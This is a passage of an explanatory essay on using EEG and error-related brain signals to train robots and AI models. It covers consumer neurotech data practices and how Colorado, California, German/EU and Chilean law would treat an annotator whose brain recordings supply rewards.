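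The researcher Anna Wexler, whom SoylentNews also quotes, replies that neural data can't really reveal private thoughts currently, and that anything they do reveal can be learned in other ways. Experiments on AI feedback give this view some support. Mouse movements and webcam data helped predict which chatbot answers people preferred, while EEG added nothing to existing reward models in *VLFEEDBACK-EEG*. People also can't fully control some signals from outside the brain, such as heart rate and pupil size.

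One response is to protect more than brain data. According to EBRAINS's *Mind Your Mind Guide* (2026), UNESCO uses the term "indirect neural data" for information from technologies such as eye tracking, heart rate monitors and the analysis of facial expressions. Pintarelli and Oxley (2025) argue in *Beyond neural data* for protecting people from inferences about their mental state and health, whichever technology is used to make them. Oxley runs Synchron, which makes brain implants, and so has a commercial interest in rules that don't single out brain data. The argument is still sound, because a worker whose employer monitors their mood is no better off if the employer uses a camera instead of a brain sensor.

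José Muñoz, a researcher affiliated with Harvard, takes a similar view in The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it’s used, not where it’s from* (2026). He notes that US state laws define brain data differently, which makes it harder for scientists to collect and share recordings. He argues that rules based on use would protect researchers and the people whose data they use, without halting research. The table applies a simple version of each approach to four cases.

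| Practice | Rules based on source | Rules based on use |
|---|---|---|
| A university studies attention with EEG | Strict | Light |
| A developer trains a robot on volunteers' ErrPs | Strict | Moderate, with consent to that use |
| An employer ranks annotators' attention with EEG | Strict | Strict |
| An employer ranks annotators' attention with a webcam | None | Strict |

Rules based on use give better results in the first and last cases. They restrict harmless research less, and an employer can't escape them by replacing the headset with a camera. But they work only if somebody knows how the data is used. Workers can't see what an employer does with a recording a year later, even if they can see the headset. And if people learn to read new signals in old recordings, some uses won't be known when the recordings are made.

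Raw brain recordings may reveal more as software improves, which is a good reason to add one rule specific to them, a short limit on how long anyone may keep them without separate permission. The same reasoning applies to raw video. The case is somewhat stronger for brain recordings, because people have a lifetime's experience of what their faces reveal and almost none of what an EEG might.

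## Law and commercial practice

Companies already train AI on brain recordings, but seldom on people's reactions to a machine's mistakes. Makers of consumer headbands use their customers' recordings to build general models of brain activity, and robotics companies have begun to record people's brains while they demonstrate tasks. Most of the new laws on neural data protect customers, but some exclude workers, such as paid annotators whose ErrPs train a robot.

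### Training on customers' recordings

For a year-long investigation published in late 2026, reporters at Science examined the privacy policies of 57 companies that sell devices for recording the brain's electrical activity. Bradbury (2026), in *Muse sleep band users weren’t told their brain data was training AI*, reports that only six explicitly ruled out selling brain data. Eleven had a policy that covered only visitors to their website and four had none, so about a quarter had no policy for the data their devices collected. More than two-thirds allowed recordings to pass to a new owner if the company was bought. These counts show what the companies left themselves free to do, and those that didn't rule out selling brain data may never have sold any.

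Interaxon, the Canadian maker of the Muse headband, trained a model on about 50,000 hours of its users' EEG. It removed names and email addresses first, but its privacy policy didn't explicitly mention this use. After *Science* asked about it, the company changed the policy, and its chief marketing officer agreed that users should be told. Emotiv, another headset maker, trains its "Large Brain Model" partly on customers' recordings. Tom's Hardware's *Wearable sleep trackers are using your brainwaves to train AI models* reports that Emotiv also updated its policy after questions from *Science*, and now requires customers to opt in to this use.

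Sleep recordings contain no reactions to a robot's actions, so they can't supply its rewards. They might still improve the decoder, since pretraining on other EEG seems to have helped in Zhang and colleagues' image-generation experiment. Data from someone who bought a headband to sleep better could therefore help a company read its annotators' ErrPs. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because most consumer devices have one to six electrodes, while a typical clinical system has 19 to 25.

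The pattern predates the Science investigation. According to Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People’s Privacy?*, the Neurorights Foundation reviewed 30 consumer companies in 2024 and found that nearly all had complete control over the data their users provided. Open Knowledge Foundation's *The neurotech booth at RightsCon that never happened* (2026) describes how companies keep their devices from being classed as medical and their recordings from being classed as sensitive data, since stricter rules would apply to both classes.

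Some companies may start paying for recordings. According to Mediafax, the Chinese company MATRIX is developing a platform where people could sell access to their sleep data, including to AI developers. Payment would at least make people aware of the exchange. It would also appeal most to people who need the money, which worries the specialists Science interviewed.

### Recording people who teach robots

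The closest commercial work to neural feedback for robots is an early-stage trial by Encord, which sells training data, and Zander Labs, a German company. Zander Labs' founder, Thorsten Zander, led the experiment in which volunteers steered a cursor without knowing it. PCWPlus' *Agyhullámok segítségével tanítanák és tennék ügyesebbé a robotokat* describes people playing Jenga in a Californian warehouse while wearing a headband with a camera that films what they see. Sensors record their EEG, and software looks for patterns that suggest surprise, uncertainty or intention.

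The headband records the brain activity of the person doing the task, whereas in the experiments that used ErrPs as rewards, people reacted to something the machine did. If a player nudges the wrong block and the decoder detects an error, the label can keep a robot from copying that part of the demonstration, much as Poole and Lee proposed. But the label doesn't measure the quality of the robot's own later attempts, which will include mistakes that no human demonstrator makes.

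Demonstrators may be easier to decode than observers, as players were in Poole and Lee's games, but reaching for blocks also disturbs the EEG.

Labels derived from brain signals have commercial appeal because they might reduce the amount of robot demonstration data a client has to buy. The Miami Herald reports that Encord's workers guide robots by hand using expensive rigs, and that clients pay up to $1,000 an hour for the data. At the top rate, 1,000 hours would cost $1 million, so labels that reduced the hours needed by 5% would be worth $50,000. It is unknown whether brain labels can achieve such a reduction.

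BrainCo, a maker of brain-computer interfaces, has a similar product. eWeek's *BrainCo Unveils EEG Platform That Lets Users Control Robots With Brain Signals* describes a system that combines human demonstrations and data from robots and simulations with EEG recorded from the person teaching the robot. The EEG is meant to capture that person's intent.

Zander Labs advertises something closer to an ErrP reward, since the signal would come from an operator's reaction to the machine. Its *Aligned Machines* offers "reward and correction signals derived from operator cognition" for teaching robots and operating them remotely. The company also proposes using the reactions of drivers and passengers to check the actions of self-driving cars. It reports detecting known brain responses with a few printed electrodes on hairless skin, which could remove much of the trouble with caps and gel. In 2023,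 Germany's cybersecurity innovation agency signed a €30 million contract with the company. The contract shows serious investment, but the company's advertising is not evidence that the signals train a better robot.

### What is binding and what is not

Several official bodies have published views on brain data since 2025, but most of these documents are not legally binding. The table lists them separately from the laws.

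| Document | Status | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology (November 2025) | Guidance to governments | Asks for explicit consent and transparency, and warns against monitoring workers' productivity |
| European ethics group's statement on neuro-AI (September 2026) | Advice to the European Commission | Asks for clearer protection of brain data and of inferences from them |
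| UK citizens' jury (2026) | Advice to the data protection regulator | Asks for opt-in consent and plain explanations |
| MIND Act (introduced in September 2025) | Bill in the US Congress | Would have the Federal Trade Commission study neural data and recommend rules |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Binding in the EU | Regulates all personal data, with extra limits on sensitive kinds |
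| AI Act, ban on inferring emotions at work | Binding in the EU since February 2025 | Prohibits the practice, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Colorado and California amendments (2024) | Binding in those states | Add neural data to the sensitive data in existing privacy laws |
| Chile's constitutional amendment (2021) | Binding in Chile | Protects brain activity and information derived from it |

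Guidance can still matter, because regulators may use it to interpret vague laws. UNESCO's Recommendation asks governments to apply their existing laws, as the Open Knowledge Foundation notes. The European ethics group goes further. ERA Portal Austria's *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026) lists the group's five recommendations, which include defining the protection of brain data under EU data protection law, protecting people when others use such data in consequential decisions, and reviewing how well current EU rules fit. The group evidently thinks the current protection is unclear, since it asks the EU to define it.

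The MIND Act would begin a process that might lead to new rights for annotators, but it wouldn't create any by itself. The bill lapses if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

Support for new human rights to protect the brain has weakened somewhat. *Neurotechnologies in the AI Act* observes that UN and European bodies see no evident need for them, and that the Neurorights Foundation has removed its call for new rights from its website. If existing law is enough, it should give a clear answer in a simple case.

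Suppose a robotics company employs an annotator to watch a robot for several hours a day while wearing an EEG headset. A decoder turns the annotator's ErrPs into rewards for the robot. The company keeps the recordings, doesn't use them to identify anyone, and has a signed consent form.

### The annotator in Colorado

Colorado was the first US state to protect neural data in its privacy law. According to Scientific American, four states now protect direct recordings of nerve activity: Colorado, California, Montana and Connecticut. Colorado's law defines "biological data" as data from measuring a person's body, including its neural activity, that a company uses or intends to use "for identification purposes". The definition explicitly includes neural data.

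This can be read in two ways. On the broad reading, the second sentence covers all neural data, whatever a company does with it. The legislature's justification for the amendment supports this reading, because it concerns how much brain recordings can reveal, which has little to do with identifying people. On the narrow reading, neural data is one example of biological data, so it is covered only if it meets the same condition as other biological data. The narrow reading is more natural, because an example normally has to belong to the class it illustrates. It would leave ErrP training outside the amendment, since the company already knows who is wearing the headset and uses the recordings to learn what they noticed.

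The question would be decisive for someone whose household robot learned from their ErrPs. But even the broad reading would not help an annotator who is paid to wear the headset, because Colorado's privacy law defines a consumer as a resident acting as an individual or for a household, and excludes people acting in an employment context.

A separate Colorado amendment, in force since July 2025, does cover employees and contractors. It concerns biometric identifiers, which include data about a person's biological characteristics that *can* be processed to identify them uniquely. Raw EEG may qualify, since researchers have identified people from their brain responses, at least within small groups. An employer can make consent to collecting such identifiers a condition of the job only for a few purposes, such as controlling access to secure places, recording working hours and improving safety,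 and training a robot isn't one of them. But the amendment also allows uses that an employee would reasonably expect from the job description, so a company that advertised for "neural feedback annotators" would have a good defence.

Federal law adds little protection. The US has no general privacy law, and its health privacy rules apply mainly to healthcare providers and insurers. The Americans with Disabilities Act allows employers to require medical examinations of current staff only if they are job-related and necessary for the business. An EEG that could reveal epilepsy might count as an examination, but a company would reply that it looks only for reactions to a robot. *All the World's Neural Data, No Common Rule* (2026), an advisory from the US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes wider gaps in federal and state law as devices that read brain and muscle signals reach consumers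 at commercial scale.

The annotator would have more protection in California. The state's law covers workers as well as customers, at companies above a certain size, and its definition of neural data doesn't require that the data be used to identify someone. The annotator could ask what data the company holds and have it deleted, subject to exceptions. People in California can also limit some uses of their sensitive data, but only when a company uses the data to infer characteristics about them. A company could argue that an ErrP reward describes the robot's action rather than the annotator. That argument would fail if the company also used the recordings to score the annotator's attention.

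### The annotator in Germany

In Germany, the GDPR applies whether or not the recordings count as sensitive, because they are information about an identifiable person. Removing the annotator's name doesn't change this as long as the company, or anyone else using reasonable means, can still link the recording to the annotator. The same is true of customers' recordings that companies describe as "de-identified".

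The company needs a legal basis for the recording and has to explain its purpose. It can collect only what that purpose requires, which favours a headset that sends error probabilities and deletes the raw EEG. It would probably also have to write a risk assessment before recording.

Sensitive data need stronger justification, usually explicit consent. Open Forum's *Your brain for sale* notes that it is unsettled whether brain signals qualify as biometric or health data. The biometric category covers only data processed to identify someone uniquely, a condition much like Colorado's, and ErrP training doesn't do that. Brain signals are more likely to count as health data, because EEG can reveal neurological disorders. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data can be sensitive if they reveal sensitive information indirectly, which supports treating raw EEG as health data. The case for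 treating a stream of error probabilities the same way is much weaker.

If the recordings don't count as sensitive data, the annotator loses the extra protection but keeps the ordinary protection. In Colorado, however, a recording that falls outside the definition of sensitive data can have almost no protection.

In Germany, a signed consent form may not be enough. Consent must be freely given, and EU regulators doubt that employees can usually refuse their employer. Under German law, courts must consider the employee's dependence on the employer, but consent can be voluntary if the employee gains a legal or economic advantage. A bonus for wearing the headset might help the company show that consent was voluntary, although a large bonus also makes refusal harder. Letting employees do the same work with a button instead of the headset would be better evidence of a free choice. If the company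 has a works council, it also needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance.

An annotator who withdraws consent can usually have the recordings deleted. What happens to the decoder and the robot trained with them is less clear. In a 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board wrote that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, and that regulators could order a company to erase a model developed unlawfully. A robot's control policy learned from thousands of error probabilities probably contains very little about any one annotator, so regulators are unlikely to order its erasure if the training was lawful and the annotator withdrew consent afterward.

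### Whether noticing an error is an emotion

The AI Act could prohibit the arrangement even if the annotator freely consents. It bans AI systems that infer a person's emotions in the workplace, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's guidelines apply the ban to inferences from biometric data. Unlike the GDPR, the Act does not require biometric data to identify anyone, so EEG would very likely count.

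The Act doesn't mention error perception. Its preamble gives examples of emotions, including anger, disgust, surprise and satisfaction, and excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. The company would argue that noticing an error is a judgement rather than an emotion. A proofreader can notice a missing comma without feeling anything, and the decoder's output labels the robot's action.

Surprise, however, is on the list. If the decoder also flags unexpected successes, as some experiments on surprise suggest it might, it is hard to deny that it detects surprise, even if the company calls its output something else. Whether the company may use the headset at all could then depend on what the feedback-related negativity measures, which scientists dispute.

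The company still has the better argument if it uses the signals only to detect errors. The ban concerns inferring emotions, and a brain response that often accompanies surprise doesn't establish that the person felt surprised. Similarly, under the preamble, detecting a smile doesn't count unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. But the Commission's guidelines favour a wide reading of "emotion", so the company would be taking a real risk.

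Small changes to the system could make it count as legally restricted emotion recognition. A decoder infers an emotion if it labels the annotator "frustrated" or estimates whether a viewer is satisfied with an image. Encord and Zander Labs' trial looks for signs of surprise, so it would be legally riskier in a German warehouse than in a Californian one. The think tank CFG expects the EU's AI rules to affect consumer devices that recognise emotions or profile people's thinking.

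The exception for safety probably wouldn't apply. A system that stopped a robot arm before it hit someone might qualify, but collecting rewards to improve a later robot is a commercial purpose. The Act's exemption for AI systems still in development might not apply either, because although the robot may be unfinished, the company is already using the decoder on a worker for its intended purpose.

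If the ban does not cover the error decoder, other parts of the Act may still apply. The Act classes systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance as high-risk, which brings duties such as human oversight. A system that scores annotators on planted errors to decide how much weight to give their feedback comes close to this category, and would clearly belong there if the scores were used to set their pay.

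### The annotator in Chile

Chile's constitution offers the most direct protection. Since 2021 it has required the law to safeguard brain activity and the information that comes from it. This requirement applies whether or not the information identifies a person, and it does not exclude workers.

The Supreme Court applied the amendment in August 2023, in a case against Emotiv. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, bought one of the company's headsets. He couldn't export his own recordings without a paid licence, and Emotiv kept them for research in a form it described as anonymous. According to Open Forum, the protection of mental integrity was the deciding issue. The court ruled that the research use required express consent, which accepting general terms of service did not provide, and ordered Emotiv to delete Girardi's data.

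By the same reasoning, the employer would need the annotator's specific consent to train the robot on the recordings, and separate consent to use them for anything else, even if it removed names from them.

Like other Chilean judgments, the ruling binds only the parties, so another court could decide differently. Girardi was a customer who could stop using the headset without losing a job, and the court did not decide when a worker's consent is free. The annotator could also rely on Chile's labour code, which limits employers' powers by reference to workers' constitutional rights. The court ordered the recordings deleted but did not decide what should happen to any model already trained on them. A broader data protection law, due to take effect on December 1, 2026, should create a dedicated regulator for such complaints.

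A company that wants to avoid German or Chilean law can hire its annotators in Colorado, because they can watch a robot remotely. Open Knowledge Foundation describes companies that already route brain data through whichever jurisdiction has the least oversight. The company could probably still sell the finished robot in Germany, since the AI Act's ban applies to systems that infer emotions and the robot itself would not infer any.
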